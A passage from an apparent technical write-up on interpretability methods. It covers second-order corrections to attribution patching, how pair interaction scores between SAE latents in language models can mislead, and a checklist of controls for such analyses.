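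A single step makes the estimates worse only for Pythia-410M on IOI, because the patches are so long that the correction overshoots. Five steps reduce the error to 18.0%, slightly below the uncorrected 22.3%.

Using more steps doesn't remove the remaining error. Combining estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps still left an error of 17.6%, although the theoretical bound is 16 times smaller for 20 steps than for 5, so the error probably has another source. The same may be true of the results for facts. In Gemma-2-2B, Integrated Gradients with ten steps stopped at almost the same error as the five-step correction, 40.6%, even though both methods should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller.

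Better estimates can change which heads appear to belong to a circuit. In GPT-2, L4H11 has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction moves it to 12th. For Greater-Than, the method found 83% of the true top five heads with five steps, up from 70%. The full ranking of heads hardly changed in most tests.

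For the SAE latents in GPT-2, the average error fell by more than 80%, from 0.000048 to 0.000009 in layer 5 and from 0.000669 to 0.000097 in layer 9, but it was already small. A single latent usually changes the activation much less than a whole head does, so the gradient alone is often enough.

### The missing cross terms

All these corrections use a component's curvature along its own patch, which improves the estimate of the effect of patching that component alone. For two components patched together, they omit the interaction, which is the cross term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ holds the mixed derivatives with respect to the two components. In the smooth AND, five steps give almost exactly the right drop in output for removing each latent alone, 0.99. The two estimates sum to nearly 2, but removing both latents lowers the output by only 0.99.

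GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Zhang and Wang estimate that the number of HVPs required to measure all the cross terms grows with the square of the number of components, and they omit these measurements because researchers usually rank components one at a time. Measuring the cross terms between latents at a single position takes fewer HVPs, since one HVP per latent covers its curvature with all the others.

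An appendix to their paper describes a faster version that handles all components in one HVP. Taken literally, this version would include the cross terms, because it would compute ½δᵢᵀ(Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + …) for component i. That would be component i's share of the correction for patching all components at once, which can differ greatly from the correction for patching component i alone.

The one-component correction can still help measure a component's total interaction with its bypass. An experimenter could estimate the noising score from the clean run and the denoising score from the corrupted run, correct both for curvature, and subtract. For a quadratic output, the result is exactly the interaction term from the four runs. Like that term, it would not identify which other components are responsible.

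For example, a backup head can be modeled with the OR function q + a − qa, where q is the main pathway and a is the backup. When the main pathway is intact (q = 1), the backup's gradient and its own curvature are both zero. The corrected score is therefore also zero, which is correct for removing the backup alone. Among the second-order terms, only the mixed derivative between the backup and the main pathway, which is −1, shows the backup's role.

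## How pair scores mislead, and how to check them

The score of −1 between a backup head and the main pathway is easy to interpret because the example has only two parts and a known output. In a real model, a score like this can also come from the scale of the output, a normalisation step or a dictionary that splits one concept between two latents. A score of zero can also mislead, because strong interactions of opposite sign cancel when an index averages them.

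### Output scale

Suppose a logit starts at −4 and each of two latents adds 2 to it. The logit is −4 with neither latent, −2 with either one alone, and 0 with both, so the second difference is 0. If the experimenter instead measures the probability of a yes-or-no answer, the values are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.500, and the second difference is about 0.28. The latents look synergistic only because the curve from logits to probabilities gets steeper between −4 and 0.

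The size and sign of this false interaction depend on the starting point and on the scale:

| Starting logit | Second difference in logits | In probability | In log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

An interaction that vanishes or changes sign when the output is rescaled is weak evidence about the latents. Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs. For example, if adding latent A raises the output when latent B is absent but lowers it when B is present, no such rescaling can make their effects additive. When the direction of each latent's effect doesn't depend on whether the other is present, some order-preserving rescaling always removes the interaction.

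The logit difference is a sensible default for a choice between two answers, because the last layer computes logits as weighted sums. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used the log-odds of the correct class, log(P/(1 − P)), which equals the logit difference when there are two classes. With more classes, the log-odds depends nonlinearly on all the other logits, so it can still create interactions.

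### Normalisation

Before each attention or MLP layer, a transformer usually divides the activation by its length, up to a constant, so the effect of every latent depends on every other latent. Suppose the fixed part of an activation has length 12, and latents A and B add vectors of length 9 and 8, perpendicular to the fixed part and to each other. The output is the component along A's direction after the division. It is 9/15 = 0.60 with A alone and 9/17 = 0.53 with both latents. Without A it is 0, with or without B, so the second difference is −0.07, even though B affects the output only by changing the activation's length.

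The model does compute this interaction, but it is not specific to the pair. B shrinks A's effect by 12% and other latents' effects by similar percentages, so B's row in a table of pair scores will be roughly proportional to its partners' single effects. The problem is small when the fixed part is long. If its length were 120 instead of 12, B would shrink A's effect by only 0.2%. The problem should be worst for latents that help reconstruct the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in several models, since removing one of them can change the length of the whole activation.

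The experimenter can separate the two sources by repeating the four runs with every later normalisation divisor frozen at its value from the original run. Any second difference that remains does not come from normalisation.

### One concept in two latents

Suppose a neuron's output rises with the strength of one concept, up to a ceiling of 1, and the concept adds 2 to the neuron's input. A dictionary with one latent for the concept gives outputs of 0 and 1, and there is no pair to score. Another dictionary might have two latents with the same direction, each adding 1. The four runs then give 0, 1, 1 and 1, the same as the OR pair. A reader could infer from the score of −1 that two features back each other up, when the model has one feature whose effect levels off.

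Partial overlap between latents has a similar effect. *C²R* (2026) models a second latent that contains a fraction α of the first one's direction. Even if the output curves only along the first latent's direction, with curvature h, the pair's interaction is αz₁z₂h, where z₁ and z₂ are the latents' values.

Choosing the strongest latents as players makes this problem more likely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts two latents as redundant if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

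Duplicate latents do not always show up as redundant in pair scores, because they may not be active together. In 21.5% of the pairs with similar directions, the two latents were active at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3% one latent's positions lay mostly within the other's. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" was active 316 times and one for possessives such as "whose" 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. When the researchers added each direction at positions where neither latent was active, both raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the output had a cosine of 0.94. Such a pair rarely gets a score because its latents are rarely active together. If a third latent interacts with the concept they share, that interaction is attributed to one of the pair on some prompts and to its duplicate on others.

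No single measure of similarity finds all duplicates. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but identical activity. They also measure causal similarity by comparing how removing each latent changes the output. If the output is linear in the activation, causal similarity cannot exceed the similarity of the latents' activity. It would therefore be close to zero for the Pythia pair, whose shared effect became visible only when both directions were added at the same positions.

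A split may also reflect the training objective more than the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a case where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scores better on reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two latents. It also reports that an SAE for GPT-2 small spreads a single two-valued attribute, a position in the indirect-object task, over at least ten latents. These latents are active on mostly separate sets of prompts, and the survey found no study showing that they have distinct roles.

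When two players look like duplicates, the experimenter can merge them and run the model with the merged contribution at half strength. If the two contributions are equal and parallel, this gives the same activation as removing one of them. If the output at half strength accounts for the pair score, the interaction is only the model's nonlinear response to one concept. The experimenter can also retrain the dictionary from another random start, because a redundancy between two real features should reappear.

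### Interactions that cancel

Let the output be 1 when an odd number of the latents A, B and C are present, and 0 otherwise. Adding or removing any one latent changes the output. The second difference for A and B is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 without C and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2 with C. These average to 0, so by symmetry every pair has a Banzhaf, Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap score of 0. If all eight coalitions are weighted equally, the best-fitting formula with single and pair terms predicts 1/2 for each coalition and explains none of the variation.

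Three-way parity is an extreme case, but it shows why pair scores of zero are not evidence of additivity. The problem shows up in the average squared second difference, which is 4, and in predictions for unseen coalitions, which fail completely. An experimenter who finds either sign should measure the pair with and without likely third latents.

### Interactions by context size

Breaking the score down by context size, a method that dates from 2020, can reveal such cancellation. For latents i and j, let I⁽ᵐ⁾ be the average second difference over all contexts with exactly m other players. The Shapley interaction index is the plain average of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over all m. In the parity example, I⁽⁰⁾ is −2 and I⁽¹⁾ is +2, which cancel in the average.

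In their 2021 study, Deng and colleagues applied this breakdown to networks that classify images or rows of data, using image patches or data columns as players. They measured the average absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾. It was usually large when the context held less than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of the players, and small when the context held about half. They called this a representation bottleneck and concluded that networks struggle to learn interactions of intermediate complexity.

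They explained the pattern through training. The number of contexts of size m is C(n − 2, m), which is largest in the middle. If the training signals from different contexts point in unrelated directions, averaging over many contexts weakens them. Under that assumption, the strength of learning is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same U-shape in vision transformers, models of 3D shapes and text models such as BERT. It appeared by the tenth round of training and persisted. The formula matched the measured curves closely, but only after they replaced the number of players with a much smaller "effective" number, which makes the match less impressive.

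There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. I⁽ᵐ⁾ is itself an average over C(n − 2, m) contexts, so interactions that change sign will cancel most where there are most contexts. Take 16 players whose output is the parity of just three of them. For two of the three, a context of size m contains the third with probability m/14, so

I⁽ᵐ⁾ = 4m/14 − 2

In this example, the size of I⁽ᵐ⁾ falls from 2 in the empty context to 0 at m = 7, then rises back to 2 when all other players are present, even though every individual second difference has a size of exactly 2. Assigning an independent random output to each coalition also produces a U-shape. With 16 players, the typical size of I⁽⁷⁾ would be about 1/59 of that of I⁽⁰⁾, because I⁽⁷⁾ averages over 3,432 contexts. A U-shaped curve therefore does not prove that interactions are weak in medium-sized contexts.

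Results from other networks also limit the claim. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones. Training seldom changed the profile much in convolutional image networks, which suggests that the profile depends more on the architecture and the measurement than on learning. In graph networks, training did change the profile, often shifting it towards middle-sized groups. In one model that predicts properties of molecules, the profile peaked at groups of nine atoms, in a graph that linked each atom to its eight nearest neighbours.

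Later studies of training use "order" to mean the number of players in an AND or OR interaction, not the size of the context, so their results do not contradict the U-shape. According to *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), networks first lose the medium and large interactions present at initialisation and mainly encode small ones, then gradually learn larger ones as they begin to overfit. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports that larger interactions are rarer in the first phase, while overfitting usually produces a spindle-shaped distribution, widest at middle sizes.

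None of these studies scored latents, so they don't establish a profile for them. When scores are broken down by context size, it helps to report the average squared second difference alongside I⁽ᵐ⁾. If the squares stay large where I⁽ᵐ⁾ is small, the interactions are changing sign across contexts and canceling in the average.

### Roles and relations

Second differences are symmetric, since swapping i and j doesn't change the formula. A nonzero score between a latent for "Anna" and a latent for "agent" (the one who acts) therefore means only that their joint effect is not additive, which doesn't establish that Anna is the agent.

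Some researchers treat non-additive effects as evidence of richer relations. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) added a component that multiplies SAE latents and argued that networks encode how concepts combine as well as which concepts are present. In one experiment, changing one "integration feature" had a non-additive effect on words grouped by formality and emotion (p = 0.027), but Claflin had selected this feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same two properties. Even if the effect is reliable, it shows only that formality and emotion combine non-additively, not that the model represents a relation between them.

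A score that uses only latent values cannot distinguish two sentences in which those values are the same. Suppose that the same five latents (Anna, Ben, calling, agent and patient) are active with the same values in "Anna called Ben" and "Ben called Anna". Any score computed from the list of values z is a function s(z), so it is the same for both sentences. The pair terms in PolySAE's decoder have the same limit. Koromilas and colleagues describe them as binding two features, but the term zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ would be the same vector in both sentences.

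Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the same point about adding vectors. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whichever animal is on top. A network could distinguish the two scenes by computing Ax + By, where x is the vector for the animal on top, y is the vector for the one below, and A and B are fixed matrices. A dictionary trained on such activations would probably contain two latents for "duck", one for each role, which they call echo features. A single latent would then be enough to tell the scenes apart. Echo features also make it risky to merge latents just because their descriptions match.

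A latent for "duck on top" could still be one indivisible concept that the network learned separately. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests for this by fitting a role-and-filler description to a network while withholding some combinations, such as "cats" as subject, and then checking whether the description extends to them. The description extended to the withheld combinations for networks known to combine roles and fillers systematically, and failed to for networks known not to.

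In practice, two sentences rarely activate exactly the same latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives in front of nouns and compared the latents active on the noun. Some latents active for "shovel" alone could become inactive for "yellow shovel", though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Swapping two names would probably change some latents too, but that change alone would not be evidence of a role.

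The proof also does not cover second differences measured in the model. One way to make the scores differ is to treat each latent at each token position as a separate player. The "Anna" latent is then one player at the first word and another at the last, and the two sentences activate different players.

Scores can also differ because of content outside the players, which removal by subtraction leaves in place. Suppose this content includes a signal r that is +1 in the first sentence, where Anna called, and −1 in the second, where Ben called. Suppose also that the output is r × A × G, where A and G are 1 when the latents for "Anna" and "agent" are present and 0 when they are removed. The second difference is then +1 for the first sentence and −1 for the second, although all latent values are the same. Rebuilding the activation from the latents alone would discard r and make the scores equal.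 But r carries the role information, so the experimenter would have to make r a player, or patch it, to study how the model represents the role.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, provide evidence that role information can lie outside a list of active concepts. They used sentences with swapped roles, such as a doctor treating a nurse or the reverse, in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They approximated each activation as a sum of up to 16 directions, each tied to a word in the vocabulary, and kept the remainder separately. These directions are not SAE latents, but the split resembles one between 16 players and a fixed part. A linear classifier then tried to tell the roles apart at the end of the sentence:

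| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 97.5–98.9% |
| Remainder | 94.9–98.4% |
| Random directions, same number | 58.9–64.3% |
| Word directions | 57.3–58.7% |

The high accuracies are for pairs of nouns the classifier had already seen. For a new pair, accuracy on the whole activation was 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier had not learned a general direction for "agent". The word directions were also sometimes relevant to roles. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten word directions most active at the noun reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy stayed at 92% on questions asking which participant matched a cue about a profession.

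An experimenter who claims that a pair score reflects a role should swap the roles, check that the score changes as predicted, and repeat the test with a name that does not appear in the sentence. The test with an absent name can overturn a result. When Dawlah and colleagues pushed activations in Gemma-3-27B-IT along a direction fitted to an entity's role, their measure of binding changed by up to −0.18, but an equally strong push along the direction for an absent entity changed it by −0.22.

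### A checklist

1. Run an affine control. Replace the layers after the edit with a weighted sum of the activation's entries and repeat the whole analysis. Every score should be zero up to rounding, as Ma and colleagues found. Then convert the result to the output scale of the real experiment. Any scores that appear at this step come from the scale.

2. Plant known interactions. Replace the model with formulas such as an additive output, an AND, a three-way parity and one concept split between two latents, and use the same number of players and coalitions as in the real experiment. The method should recover the AND. The parity and the split concept show which errors it cannot detect. One planted third-order output in the tests by Ma and colleagues left 18% of the variation unexplained by singles and 6.6% unexplained by pairs.

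3. Compare with a rotated basis. Mix the players' contributions at random while preserving their sum, and score the mixtures. If their interactions are just as strong, the result is not specific to the latents. Make this comparison for each prompt as well as for the average. For number comparison in Mistral-7B, the latents were more additive than the median rotation on only 54% of prompts.

4. Predict unseen coalitions. Fit one formula with singles and another with singles and pairs, then compare their errors on coalitions that neither fit used. Inspecting the fitted scores is no substitute. When each latent is present independently with probability 1/2, interactions among three or more latents can change without affecting the Fourier coefficient of any single latent or pair.

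5. Draw fresh samples. Dividing the same coalitions differently between fitting and testing can make a result look too stable. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the first-order residual typically varied by about 2% between such divisions, but by 14% for a given prompt when they drew new coalitions. Part of this gap may reflect averaging over prompts in the first figure. New prompts matter too, and when estimating uncertainty it is safer to resample whole documents, as Suvorikova and colleagues do, because tokens from one document are related.

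6. Remove the top pairs directly. Run all four states for each of the highest-scoring pairs, on prompts that played no part in choosing them. This matters because the largest of 120 scores would typically be about 2.8 standard errors from zero even if no pair interacted and the errors were independent. Repeat the runs in several contexts, on a second output scale and with the normalisation divisors frozen. Include randomly chosen pairs with similar single effects, since a top pair that interacts no more than they do has only large single effects to distinguish it.
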